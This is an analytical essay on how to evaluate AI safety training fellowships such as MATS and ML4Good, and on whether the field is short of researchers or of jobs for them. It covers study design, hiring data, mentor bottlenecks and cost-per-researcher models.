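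Comparing applicants can't test the second condition, even if places are assigned by lottery. Imagine 20 admitted people and 20 near misses who all apply for the same ten jobs. Without the programme, each group would get five jobs. With it, the admitted group gets eight and the near misses get two. The evaluator finds 40% of the admitted group working in the field and 10% of the near misses, which looks like a gain of 30 percentage points, but ten people are working in the field either way. So an evaluator would also need to question employers.

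Rejected applicants may also join another programme. Comparing them with MATS fellows would then measure the benefit of MATS over the next best fellowship. That is the right comparison for a donor choosing between programmes, but it understates the benefit of training for a donor who wants to know whether training works at all.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose 60% of admitted people are working in the field 18 months later, compared with 45% of near misses. The 45% is invented, but the 60% is realistic, since *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of the fellows who stayed for the extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing. The figure depends on what counts as working in the field, because a third were doing independent research and only 6% were at technical safety organisations.

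Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of finding one that is (this second figure is the study's power). The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares still in the field. The 7.85 comes from the two standards: it is (1.96 + 0.84)². For 60% and 45%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or 170 people per group. A slightly more exact version gives 173. The table uses the exact version and keeps the admitted group at 60%.

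| Near misses still in the field | Difference | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 points | 42 |
| 40% | 20 points | 97 |
| 45% | 15 points | 173 |
| 50% | 10 points | 388 |
| 55% | 5 points | 1,534 |
| 57% | 3 points | about 4,200 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. An effect of three points, like the one the 14-programme study found for grants, would be practically impossible to detect with the number of people that safety programmes train.

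A discontinuity study needs more people than a lottery does. Admitted applicants always have higher scores, so it is hard to separate the effect of admission from that of being a better applicant. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff and outcomes rise linearly with them, the study needs four times as many people, or about 690 per group.

Most programmes are far too small to do this alone. The auditor gives cohort sizes of 60 for MATS (which says a typical cohort now has more than 100 fellows), 30 for ARENA, and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs, another research fellowship. With 30 people in each group, a study could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 60% against 25%. If it found 60% against 45%, the 95% interval for the effect would run from about −10 to +40 percentage points, which somebody might well misread as showing that the programme had failed.

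The programmes could pool their data. If each of the 17 contributed the ten people just above its cutoff and the ten just below, each group would have 170 people, almost exactly enough for a simple near-miss comparison. Funders could then learn whether this kind of training makes a difference to the last people admitted, but not which programmes work, because the result would be an average across very different ones.

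A pooled study wouldn't have to cost much, because an evaluator can find most outcomes on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. Paying all 346 people $50 each to answer questions would cost $17,300, less than half the price of one MATS place. Applicants gave their details for a selection decision, so programmes would need new consent or a documented legal justification before using the scores for research. For future applicants, a consent checkbox on the application form would be enough.

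The evaluator should also publish the outcome measures and the method before seeing the data. Otherwise, a programme could analyse its old applications in private and report the result only if it was good. Whoever decides whether an applicant counts as "in the field" should not know whether the programme accepted them.

### What programme staff object to

People who run programmes have raised some of the objections, and several are good. A member of ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, says the top three of 15 participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A study of applicants near the cutoff would leave those three out. The auditor replies that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so the programme may make more difference to the people near the cutoff.

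That reply is a guess, and there are examples against it. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, has said that the safety organisation Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. If he is right, this could matter more than all the effects at the cutoff. But AI Safety Camp's organisers list two of Apollo's founders and four of its employees among their alumni, so MATS may be only partly responsible.

The best people may not all score far above the cutoff. The two stars in LawrenceC's post made ordinary first impressions. By contrast, the same ML4Good staff member can't recall anyone from the bottom 10% of those admitted who turned out to be in the top 10%. But the bottom 10% of a cohort of 15 is only one or two people, and even if the ratings were worthless, only one in ten of them would reach the top 10%. A cutoff study can help funders decide whether to fund 70 places instead of 60, but to decide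 whether the programme should exist, they would also need careful histories of its most successful alumni.

MATS's practical objection to lotteries is that its mentors choose the fellows. The mentors are unpaid volunteers, the best ones want only the best candidates, and MATS can't make them accept anyone else. It also fears that slightly weaker fellows would waste the time of mentors the field can't replace. An evaluator could still study past applicants, because that wouldn't require mentors to change any decisions. MATS has no single cutoff, since individual mentors' acceptance rates in the winter of 2023–24 ranged from 2.6% to 33%, but the evaluator could compare the last applicant each mentor accepted with the first one that mentor rejected. With about 20 mentors, it would take around nine rounds to reach 173 such pairs.

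That winter may even have produced a better comparison group, because MATS was short of money and could not admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted. Some of the rejected applicants were therefore people a mentor would have taken, and MATS described the marginal rejected applicants as "generally quite talented". A small lottery could work similarly. A mentor who can't choose between two candidates for one place could let MATS toss a coin, and nobody would have to supervise a person they didn't want.

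Studying past applicants would avoid the wait for a new cohort's results. MATS says its most important results, such as new organisations and leading research posts, usually appear 6 to 18 months after a programme ends. Its first four cohorts had all finished by the end of 2023, so their results can already be collected. Waiting is a concern because MATS staff think very powerful AI may be only a few years away, though even 18 months would be short in global health, where evaluators often follow people for three to five years. MATS is working on its own updated analysis.

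A panel of experts could give a faster answer by grading fellows' final projects, but the experts would often disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers chose between pairs of AI safety proposals. Their estimated agreement was 77%, compared with 50% for guessing, even after they had discussed their differences and only on pairs where they felt confident. Rejected applicants also have no final project to grade, so a panel could compare one programme with another but couldn't show what either added.

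MATS also says that its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers sooner, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. In its alumni survey, 10% said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. A near-miss comparison can measure this benefit if the evaluator records when each person started work. If 60% of each group ended up in the field but the admitted people got there a year earlier, a single check after three years would find no difference, even though the programme had added 0.6 years of research for each person it admitted. Some of that gain disappears if somebody else would have done the same job during the extra year.

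MATS also saves small employers the work of sorting through hundreds of applications, because its participants have already passed a demanding selection. This is valuable even if the training achieved nothing. The auditor agrees and suggests asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. This saving should be counted separately from any increase in research.

### ML4Good's response

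ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes the survey's response rate, an estimate for the people who didn't answer, a full cost per outcome and a list of caveats. ML4Good chose its outcome measures after the bootcamps but before it surveyed its alumni. It has no comparison group yet but aims to have one for its next cohort.

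ML4Good is better placed to do this than most programmes because it runs about 12 bootcamps a year, interviewing around 40 people and admitting around 20 for each. It sometimes admits everyone who meets a fixed standard, but people just below that standard are near misses too. If it compared the ten people closest to the line on each side at each bootcamp, it would have 120 per group in a year and could detect a 15-point difference in about a year and a half. A short bootcamp may well have a smaller effect, and detecting a 10-point difference would take more than three years.

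## Whether the field is short of researchers or of places for them

A programme can pass a near-miss test and still add little research if its graduates have nowhere to work. Funders and charities have said for years that AI safety is short of talent, yet many people who believed them can't find a job in it. A field can have a shortage at one level of experience, where employers can't fill posts with competent people at the pay they offer, and a surplus at another, where competent people can't find posts.

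### Six signs and how they mislead

| Sign | What it looks like when people are scarce | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per place | Few | One person may apply to many programmes, and many applicants may be unsuitable |
| Time to fill a post | Long | The employer may be slow, or may be holding out for a perfect candidate |
| Pay | Rising | AI companies bid for machine learning skills whatever happens in safety |
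| Quality of the last person hired | Falling | Employers that won't lower their standards leave posts empty instead |
| Strong candidates turned away | Hardly any | Selectors may not recognise a strong candidate |
| Trainees per mentor | Low | Programmes often fix the number in advance, and a mentor who gives an hour a week counts the same as one who gives a day |

Pay levels suggest that beginners are not scarce. MATS's stipend, about $31 an hour, is barely higher than it was after the 2023–24 cut, yet applications have risen. *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications in summer 2024 and 2,210 in summer 2026. It belongs to a series on MATS's admissions that carries MATS's name but is on a separate website and has no named author. Anthropic's fellowship pays about three times as much as MATS, but Anthropic also uses it to recruit.

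### MATS's 2,200 applicants

The summer 2026 round is the best documented. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants, after removing duplicates, and 126 offers. Its *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people accepted. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 100 mentors and 120 fellows, 12 more than the number who accepted. Those 12 may have come in separately, since at least one mentor runs his own selection.

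How many people competed for each offer depends on who counts as a competitor.

| Stage | People | People per offer |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 17.5 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 15.8 |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 6.4 |
| Got an invitation to a test or interview | 519 | 4.1 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or mentoring group | 189 | 1.5 |

The top row looks like a huge surplus of candidates, and the bottom row like ordinary competition for a good job. The figure in the bottom row is probably too low, because a mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank twenty candidates.

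The top row exaggerates the surplus. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the applicants, 569 people, had applied to MATS before, so adding up several rounds counts some people more than once. Many also apply elsewhere. One applicant, in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), advised others to polish their answers to MATS's general form because they could paste most of them into other applications. Pivotal, another research fellowship, accepts about 3% of applicants and puts similar programmes at 1 to 5%, but the same person can be counted in several of these rates. If the same 2,000 people apply to five programmes with 100 places each, every programme will report 20 applicants per place, although there are only four people per place across the five.

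MATS turned away some strong candidates. The clearest cases are the 63 people whom mentors ranked but MATS only waitlisted. There are probably more among the 1,187 who dropped out of the process after AI graders scored their materials but before any mentor saw them. MATS (2026) found that application materials explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to the ratings. The scores might look more useful if MATS had also admitted people who did badly on the test, for comparison. Even so, selection this rough must reject some people as good as those it accepts.

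Mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts before summer 2026. It should have fallen if good applicants were running out, so this is weak evidence that there were still plenty. Mentors may grade fellows against one another, which would keep the average steady even if quality changed, and the last few people admitted hardly affect an average. The largest cohort had no ratings yet when MATS did the analysis.

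Mentors also look less scarce at MATS than one might expect. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, 115 people applied to be mentors that summer and 57 took part, with 98 fellows between them, or 1.7 per mentor. A year later the ratio was 1.2. But some of the 115 may have been too inexperienced to supervise anyone, and mentoring at MATS takes much less time than supervising a beginner in a job. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and MATS's research managers provide further support.

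### Beginners, senior researchers and managers

Jobs for beginners are much harder to find than fellowships. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. About four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles, such as director or chief of staff. The count leaves out the big AI companies and unadvertised posts.

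A snapshot also makes hiring look more senior than it is, because posts that are hard to fill stay on the website longer. Suppose organisations hire equal numbers of juniors and seniors, but a senior post stays open for six months and a junior one for one month. On any given day there will be six senior adverts for every junior one. But this probably doesn't explain a figure as low as four posts out of 69, given how many juniors are looking.

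In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders, who explained why there are so few junior posts. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality of supervision suffers, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can work almost alone from the start. They rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate, because they don't have time to correct a bad hire. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

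MATS had done 31 similar interviews in early 2024, when employers mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing research programme. Several said they could use about 50 of these people, ten managers, and one or two people with original research ideas. Demand for experimenters was still strong in late 2025, but employers expected AI systems to take over much of the experimenters' work. Most of the technical organisations thought people who can start new lines of research would become more valuable within two years.

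AI has also widened the gap between junior and senior engineers. Some teams at AI companies now have agents write whole features. Juniors tend to accept badly designed code that senior engineers would catch, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. MATS has not formally checked how well the predictions from 2024 held up, so we should treat these with some caution.

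A spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs reached much the same conclusion. It found that young researchers were plentiful but people who could mentor or manage them were scarce, and that experienced operations staff and grantmakers were also hard to hire. The author acknowledges having been around AI safety for only four months and relying heavily on posts by staff of MATS and Coefficient Giving, so the review's agreement with MATS's interviews is not independent confirmation.

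The shortage of managers may matter most for beginners. A contributor to the 2024 interviews estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more researchers. If that is right, each missing manager keeps several juniors out of work. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gains in building the field would come from finding more "amplifiers", by which he means people who know enough to do research but whose main strength is managing or communicating.

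Training programmes may have contributed to this. In 2025 an applicant who had spent six months failing to get into fellowships argued that the whole system selects for research talent, although leaders most want people with management, policy and communication skills. The applicant counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for people who don't want to do research, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. The applicant also complained that employers treat a research fellowship as proof of commitment, so they prefer a researcher who moves into management to someone who has managed people for years.

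One experienced recruiter disagreed about managers, saying they could teach a technical person to manage adequately but couldn't teach a business graduate enough about the research to set priorities. The survey behind the original argument also covered leaders across effective altruism (the movement behind much of the philanthropic funding for AI safety), so its results may not apply to safety teams. The complaint is more convincing for operations and policy work, where a talent for experiments matters less.

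### Experienced people who answered the call

Interviews from 2026 with 18 professionals who were trying to enter AI safety suggest that experienced people from other fields have trouble finding work there, despite the reported shortage of senior people. The interviewees averaged 15 years of experience, in fields such as law, government, technology and healthcare. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight hiring stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in all.

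The interviewers also spoke to seven people who lead organisations or match candidates to jobs. One organisation had received 670 applications for a special-projects post. A hiring manager said each round produced at least 20 candidates who looked ready to go straight to the next stage. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and some employers preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire. The time it takes to fill a post is a poor sign of a shortage of candidates here, because it also depends on how cautious the employer is.

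Employers have some reason to be cautious. One organisation found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Recruiters also met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. Some of the 20 promising candidates might therefore have failed a proper test. But some of the caution looks like prejudice. A public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, commenting elsewhere on the same problem, had heard from several people that former government staff are too rigid for AI safety.

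Most of the 18 came forward after an earlier article about hiring problems, so people who moved into the field easily are probably missing. Few seem to have been the experienced safety researchers that technical teams lack. In the interviews, "senior" has a narrow meaning: employers want experience together with knowledge of AI safety, and often a reference from somebody they know. A better way to test outsiders could relieve some of the shortage without training anybody.

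### How many fellows the field can absorb

In December 2020, Adam Gleave, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, roughly estimated that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30% a year while still mentoring new staff properly. He thought more applicants would let them choose better people, but wouldn't necessarily lead them to hire more. He argued that research skills have to be learned by working with someone experienced, and that measures such as having trainees advise one another would at most double the growth rate.

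The number of new places then depends on the size of the field. The forum count for 2025 was about 600 technical researchers, and 80,000 Hours thinks a few thousand people work on major AI risks.

| People already in the field | New places at 10% growth | New places at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60 | 180 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 900 |

The spring 2026 review projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026, based on its author's unpublished count. That would be 2 to 42 fellows for every new place. People who leave the field also free up places. If one researcher in ten left each year (an invented rate), the most generous case would rise from 900 places to 1,200, still well short of the low projection of 2,000 fellows.

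But fewer than 2,000 people are looking for research jobs after these 2,000 fellowships. Anyone who does two fellowships in a year is counted twice, and some people do several over their careers. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes someone who already had a PhD in alignment and had completed two other technical fellowships, one of them at MATS. Other fellows go back to a job or a degree, although the students are only delaying their search for a research job.

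Policy fellows also complicate the comparison, because many hope to work for governments or think tanks, whose jobs are not in the count of 600. Of the 126 people MATS made offers to in summer 2026, up to 37 had ticked one of its two policy and governance tracks (some may have ticked both). The spring review also estimated that policy and governance fellowships produce a few hundred people a year. If its figure of 2,000 to 2,500 includes some of them, a fair comparison would count policy jobs too.

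Suppose people complete 2,250 fellowships in a year, and those who finish at least one finish 1.5 on average. Suppose also that a third of these people aren't looking for a job yet, and that a fifth of the rest want policy work. These invented figures leave 800 people looking for technical posts. There would be 4 to 13 candidates for each new place in a field of 600, but 1 to 3 in a field of 3,000, where almost everyone could find work at the top of Gleave's range. Much of the disagreement about a surplus could therefore come from not knowing how big the field is.

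Some organisations have recently grown much faster than 30%. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026) advertises for someone to help it double its staff and fill more than 40 posts a year. These organisations mostly fund or train researchers, so their growth directly creates few research jobs, and MATS's growth adds to the number of people who will want them. MATS plans to run three or more cohorts a year with over 100 fellows each, according to its *Program Talent Manager* advert, and it began an autumn cohort on 28 September 2026. That one programme would train at least 300 fellows a year, as many as the whole field could absorb if it had 3,000 people and grew by 10%.

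### Gleave's forecast

Gleave thought the imbalance would correct itself. His median guess was that if organisations kept growing by 10 to 30% a year, they would outgrow the supply of new people in three to seven years, between the end of 2023 and the end of 2027. This estimate covered work on the long-term future in general.

The forecast doesn't seem to have come true yet. MATS's applications grew by about 37% a year between summer 2024 and summer 2026, while the forum headcounts for 2022 and 2025 imply that the number of technical researchers grew by 26% a year, and even that figure is too high because some of the increase came from better searching. But applications to one programme are a rough measure of supply, and MATS deliberately drew in extra applicants for the 2026 round. Between summer 2024 and summer 2025, its applications grew by 23%, which is within Gleave's range for organisations.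 The forecast period also has more than a year left.

Even if the prediction comes true and places grow faster than applicants, applicants may not notice for a long time, because the prediction is about growth rates, not numbers of people. Suppose places grow by 30% a year and applicants by 20%. If there are 17.5 applicants per place at the start, it will take about 36 years to reach one applicant per place. If only serious candidates are counted and there are 1.5 per place, it will take about five years.

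### Why both complaints persist

The best case for a shortage of researchers comes from people who help organisations hire. A grantmaker who had spent two years at Open Philanthropy wrote that important institutions compete fiercely for a small pool of productive people who already understand the field. Organisations regularly asked him to recommend candidates, and he often had fewer to suggest than he would have liked. He thought plenty of clever people wanted to help but lacked the training and connections to be useful at once. A three-month fellowship could give some of them both at a modest cost, he thought, and some of those would go on to train others.

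He was funding such programmes, so he had a stake in the answer. But the spring 2026 review offers some support for his view, since it found that many fellowships leave places unfilled even though they reject applicants. Either good candidates are scarce, or the programmes can't recognise them.

However, a fellowship doesn't create a job for the researcher it trains. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked its alumni what they had gained. It reports that of the 123 who responded, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer. Better skills help the field, but a stronger CV mostly helps one candidate get a job over another.

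Both sides could accept that there are plenty of beginners and few experienced safety researchers. They disagree about how reliably training turns beginners into experienced researchers. Twelve weeks of training isn't enough by itself, and employers interviewed by MATS Research said three months is often too short even to tell who can work independently. Fellows gain the experience they need in the years afterwards, if someone hires them or pays for them to continue under supervision. If organisations hire hardly any juniors now, they will have the same shortage of senior researchers in 2030, unless AI systems have taken over enough of the work by then that senior researchers are no longer needed.

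### The biomedical precedent

American biomedical research is the best-known case of a field that trained more people than it could place. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, then let it stagnate. As Michael Teitelbaum of the Sloan Foundation explained in *Structural Disequilibria in Biomedical Research* (2008), research grants pay for doctoral students and postdocs, who do much of the laboratory work. More grant money therefore produces more researchers, who want grants of their own a few years later. The system works only as long as the budget keeps growing. When growth stopped, the share of applications that won funding fell from about 30% to about 20% within a few years.

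In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (2014), Bruce Alberts and three other senior scientists wrote that laboratories were training more scientists than universities, government and industry could employ. They blamed a long-held assumption that biomedical science would always grow rapidly. They said the competition was discouraging talented students and making it harder for established scientists to do their best work.

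A professor who trains ten PhDs over a career needs only one successor, so in a field that has stopped growing the other nine have to find different work. A MATS mentor can train many more people than that, and Neel Nanda has already worked with about 60 fellows. This is not a problem while the field grows quickly, but if Coefficient Giving, the main philanthropic funder, changed its mind, the effect could be the same as that of the flat budgets after 2003. MATS extensions and second fellowships could then become what postdoctoral posts became in biology, a place to wait for a permanent job.

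The comparison with biomedical research fails in several ways. Biomedical laboratories wanted more trainees than the job market could absorb, because students and postdocs were cheap labour. AI safety employers say they are limited by how many people they can supervise, so extra money might not increase hiring as it did in biology. AI companies also employ many safety researchers and pay them from commercial funds, which don't depend on philanthropists or Congress.

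People who miss out on a research job also lose much less in AI safety than they did in biology. A biologist might be close to forty before she learned that she would never run a laboratory, and much of her training was of little use anywhere else. A MATS fellow who can't find a safety job has usually spent a few months in the program, with a stipend, and can take her machine learning skills to another employer. The risk is that this employer will pay her to make AI systems more powerful.

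## When to stop paying for more trainees

A funder that wants to avoid what happened in biomedical research has to decide when to stop paying for more trainees. There are enough when the next dollar spent on training adds no more useful research than one spent on mentors, salaries, computing or new organisations.

Suppose a funder has $1 million left. It could buy about 25 fellowship places at MATS's $39,000, or it could pay five trained researchers $200,000 each to stay in the field for another year. The salaries add five years of research. If one fellow in ten goes on to do ten years of safety research that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the places add 25 years and are clearly the better purchase. If only one in fifty does, they also add five years, and the funder should stop buying places. (Everything here except the $39,000 is invented, and research that comes years later should count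 for less.)

### Why no headcount will do

The value of one more trainee tends to fall as the field grows, but it also depends on how many mentors are free, how much money there is for jobs, and what AI agents can do cheaply. All of these can change within a year. In a 2026 forum discussion, one reader expected a wave of donations from people at Anthropic, after which the field would have more money than good people to spend it on. If that happens, the right number of trainees will rise even if the number of researchers stays the same, though better agents could lower it just as quickly. A headcount target would also be hard to apply because estimates of the field's current size range from 600 to a few thousand people.

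How many trainees are enough also depends on their skills and level of experience, so a funder has to apply the rule separately to each kind of place it pays for. Employers report plenty of beginners and few managers. A funder could therefore be right to close places for people who want to learn to run experiments while still paying an experienced software manager to learn about AI safety.

### When mentors are the limit

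A small model shows how the answer can change. Suppose each mentor can guide two beginners a year, and beginners without a mentor learn nothing useful. With B beginners and M mentors,

people trained = the smaller of B and 2M

Ten mentors therefore produce 20 trained people whether they start with 20 beginners or 30. The table adds two invented prices, $40,000 for a beginner's place and $320,000 for a year of a mentor's time.

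| Mentors | Beginners | Trained | Gain from $320,000 more for beginners | Gain from $320,000 more for mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 2 |

The funder should spend on beginners in the top row and on mentors in the bottom row. In the middle row, funding either one alone achieves nothing, so the funder has to pay for one mentor and two beginners together. This costs $200,000 per trained person, 80% of it for the mentor.

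The real limit is less strict, because some beginners teach themselves or learn from one another. At these prices, adding beginners without mentors makes sense only if more than one in five would succeed, because at a one-in-five success rate, $40,000 per beginner comes to the same $200,000 per success.

Paying for mentors doesn't always increase the total amount of mentoring, either. If a researcher leaves another team to take the job, that team's beginners lose their supervisor. The money works better when it frees up mentors' time, for example by paying a research manager to take over the routine parts of supervision.

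Trained people can also become mentors later. If one in ten does so after four years, training 20 people a year gives the field two new mentors a year, who can each guide two more beginners. This is a good reason to fill every mentor's places, but it doesn't justify paying for the ten extra beginners in the bottom row, who never get the guidance they would need to become mentors.

AI Safety Camp tries to avoid the limit. It takes open applications from people who want to lead a project, helps them write a plan, and requires them to work on the project themselves. Its organisers think this is much easier than general mentoring, and it let them take 130 participants on 26 projects in the camp's ninth edition.

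The drawback may be lower quality. Oliver Habryka, who assessed a camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, was enthusiastic about only a small fraction of the project teams and recommended against funding the camp. Another critic found only two papers from 2022 or later on the camp's list, one in a second-tier journal and one at a workshop. The organisers reply that most of the value comes from what participants learn and use afterwards. One alumnus, who donated €5,000, believed that four of the six people on Apollo Research's interpretability team had attended a camp. That is impressive for one team, but people who met through the camp may have recruited one another.

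### What an added researcher costs

To compare training with other spending, a funder needs to know the cost per added researcher. Published figures differ enormously, partly because programmes leave out different things.

AI Safety Camp reports a preliminary estimate from Arb Research of $12,000 to $30,000 in funding per new researcher. If this assumes that 5 to 10% of participants become researchers, the range Holton and Yagudin thought most likely, each place cost $1,200 to $1,500. At the lowest rate in their assessment, 1.6%, that would come to $75,000 to $94,000 per new researcher. The $12,000 to $30,000 estimate includes beginners who would have entered the field anyway.

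"Funding" also leaves out unpaid work. The organisers ran the ninth edition without funding, so by this measure its researchers would have cost almost nothing. Stipends also make a large difference. For the 11th edition, the organisers wanted $70,000 to host 35 projects without stipends, or $300,000 to host 40 with them.

BlueDot's 2022 course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 for all 342. That is £1,400 for each of the 105 additional people who were later working on AI safety, including any who would have entered the field without the course. Counting only the 20 who had shown no earlier wish to work on safety, to try to exclude those people, gives £7,500 each.

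An ML4Good bootcamp costs about €30,000, mostly for staff, and admits around 20 people, so each place costs about €1,500. Each added researcher would cost €15,000 if one participant in ten entered the field because of the bootcamp, or €75,000 if one in fifty did. Both shares are invented, since ML4Good has no comparison group yet.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, attempted something more ambitious in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023). It measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of inputs designed to fool a model. For each participant, the model calculates

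QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

over 60 years, then subtracts what the same person would have produced without the programme. A professor counts as ten scientists, and a PhD student or engineer as a tenth of one. Research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay. The last column below divides the centre's cost by its QARYs.

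| Programme | Cost | QARYs | Cost per QARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
| Research scientist, 1 year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| PhD student, 5 years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | $209,000 |

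One scientist can produce 84 QARYs in a year under the model's assumptions that the scientist is ten times as able as average and that the grant moves them from an irrelevant topic to one ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying ten by ten gives 100, and discounting reduces it to 84. The PhD student has the same ability and makes the same move, but counts as a tenth of a scientist and is about half as productive as she will be at her peak. Multiplying 100 by 0.1, 0.5, five years and a time discount of about 0.5 gives 12.5, while the full model gives 8.7.

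The comparison is unfair to the PhD student because the model counts only her funded years, yet it counts the undergraduates' whole careers. It values a PhD graduate at about 0.67 of a scientist. Ten years of equally relevant research at full productivity after graduation would be worth about 88 QARYs using the model's weights, or 53 if she had a 60% chance of staying in safety. Adding the 53 would cut the cost per QARY from $29,000 to about $4,000, less than for the scientist or the student group. But the model also assumes that the grant is certain to change her topic. If the chance were 25%, the cost would rise to about $16,000.

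The centre describes its inputs as "first-pass guesses" and says that switching between two plausible views of which research is relevant could change the result a thousandfold. It also rated a $5,200 social event at the NeurIPS conference at 150 QARYs, 17 times as many as the five-year PhD. A reader who checked the published code found every ability setting equal to one and asked where the factor of ten came from. The centre doesn't seem to have favoured itself, since its own summer course came second to last. The model is most useful for finding which assumptions a ranking depends on, and it would be a mistake to choose between two programmes because one scored twice as high.

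### The cost of a PhD fellow who changes direction

The calculation for the PhD fellowships is simpler. Open Philanthropy awarded roughly $215,000 per fellow. If the grant changed the career paths of a quarter of the fellows, and 60% of those stayed in safety, then 15% of the fellows are additional safety researchers, at a cost of about $1.4 million each ($215,000 / 0.15). Nobody has measured either share for these fellowships, so the table shows the cost for a range of values of each.

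| Grant changed the path of | 40% of those stayed | 60% stayed | 80% stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.4M | $3.6M | $2.7M |
| 25% | $2.2M | $1.4M | $1.1M |
| 50% | $1.1M | $0.7M | $0.5M |
| 75% | $0.7M | $0.5M | $0.4M |

The highest figure is 15 times the lowest. The top row probably best fits fellows like those of 2022 who had already co-authored safety papers, and the lower rows probably best fit research assistants who wanted to work on safety but depended on a sponsor's project. A funder can therefore reduce this cost more by changing whom it selects than by spending less on each fellow.

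These figures don't account for displacement. If displacement cancelled half of the gain, every figure would double. But the fellows also do research before they graduate. The $1.4 million per added researcher pays for 6.7 fellows, and the quarter who changed direction do about eight years of safety research in total as students. The camp's $12,000 to $30,000 buys much less, since its participants still need years of training that someone else must pay for.

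### Programmes that follow one another

Many programmes train the same people at different stages. ML4Good (2026) looks for applicants who have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course, and want a fellowship, a job or an ambitious project next. TARA, a part-time course that first ran on 14 Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne, prepares people for fellowships such as MATS and LASR Labs. Its organisers hope to expand it to more than 1,000 trainees a year.

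Suppose 100 people take a $1,000 course, ten of them go on to a $40,000 fellowship, and four of those become researchers. The course cost $25,000 per researcher and the fellowship $100,000. A funder that ranked the programmes by cost per researcher would close the fellowship and use the money to put another 400 people through the course. If people need both stages to become researchers, the funder would then get none. Staff at each programme could truthfully say that the field would have four fewer researchers without it, but the two programmes together produced only four, at $125,000 each.

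Funders can better compare two stages by asking how expanding the earlier one would affect the later one. If the fellowship already turns away people as good as those it admits, a bigger course will only add to the number turned away, however cheap it is. But the course may be the best use of the money if fellowship places are empty because too few applicants can program well enough.

Cost per researcher also leaves out the new organisations that training programmes help to start. AI Safety Camp calls itself part incubator and part talent funnel. One of its alumni, Ariel Gil, says his AI Standards Lab began as a camp project. He also says that without the camp he would probably have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. If a new organisation like the lab hires people, it eases the shortage of jobs that most training makes worse.

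### Coefficient Giving's case for spending more

Coefficient Giving, the main philanthropic funder, thinks the field invests too little in bringing people in. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a grantmaker on its capacity-building team argues that many of the people safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by founding or joining organisations that recruit and train others. The team has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

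The argument starts from the claim that if you spend a little of your time getting an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life, you almost double what your own career achieves. The grantmaker acknowledges that this depends on how good your own research would have been and how easily you could persuade someone as talented as you. Most of the evidence concerns the second condition.

In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers without giving them a list. A programme or organisation the team was funding appeared in 60% of the answers. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and the effective altruism movement's EAG conferences with 12%.

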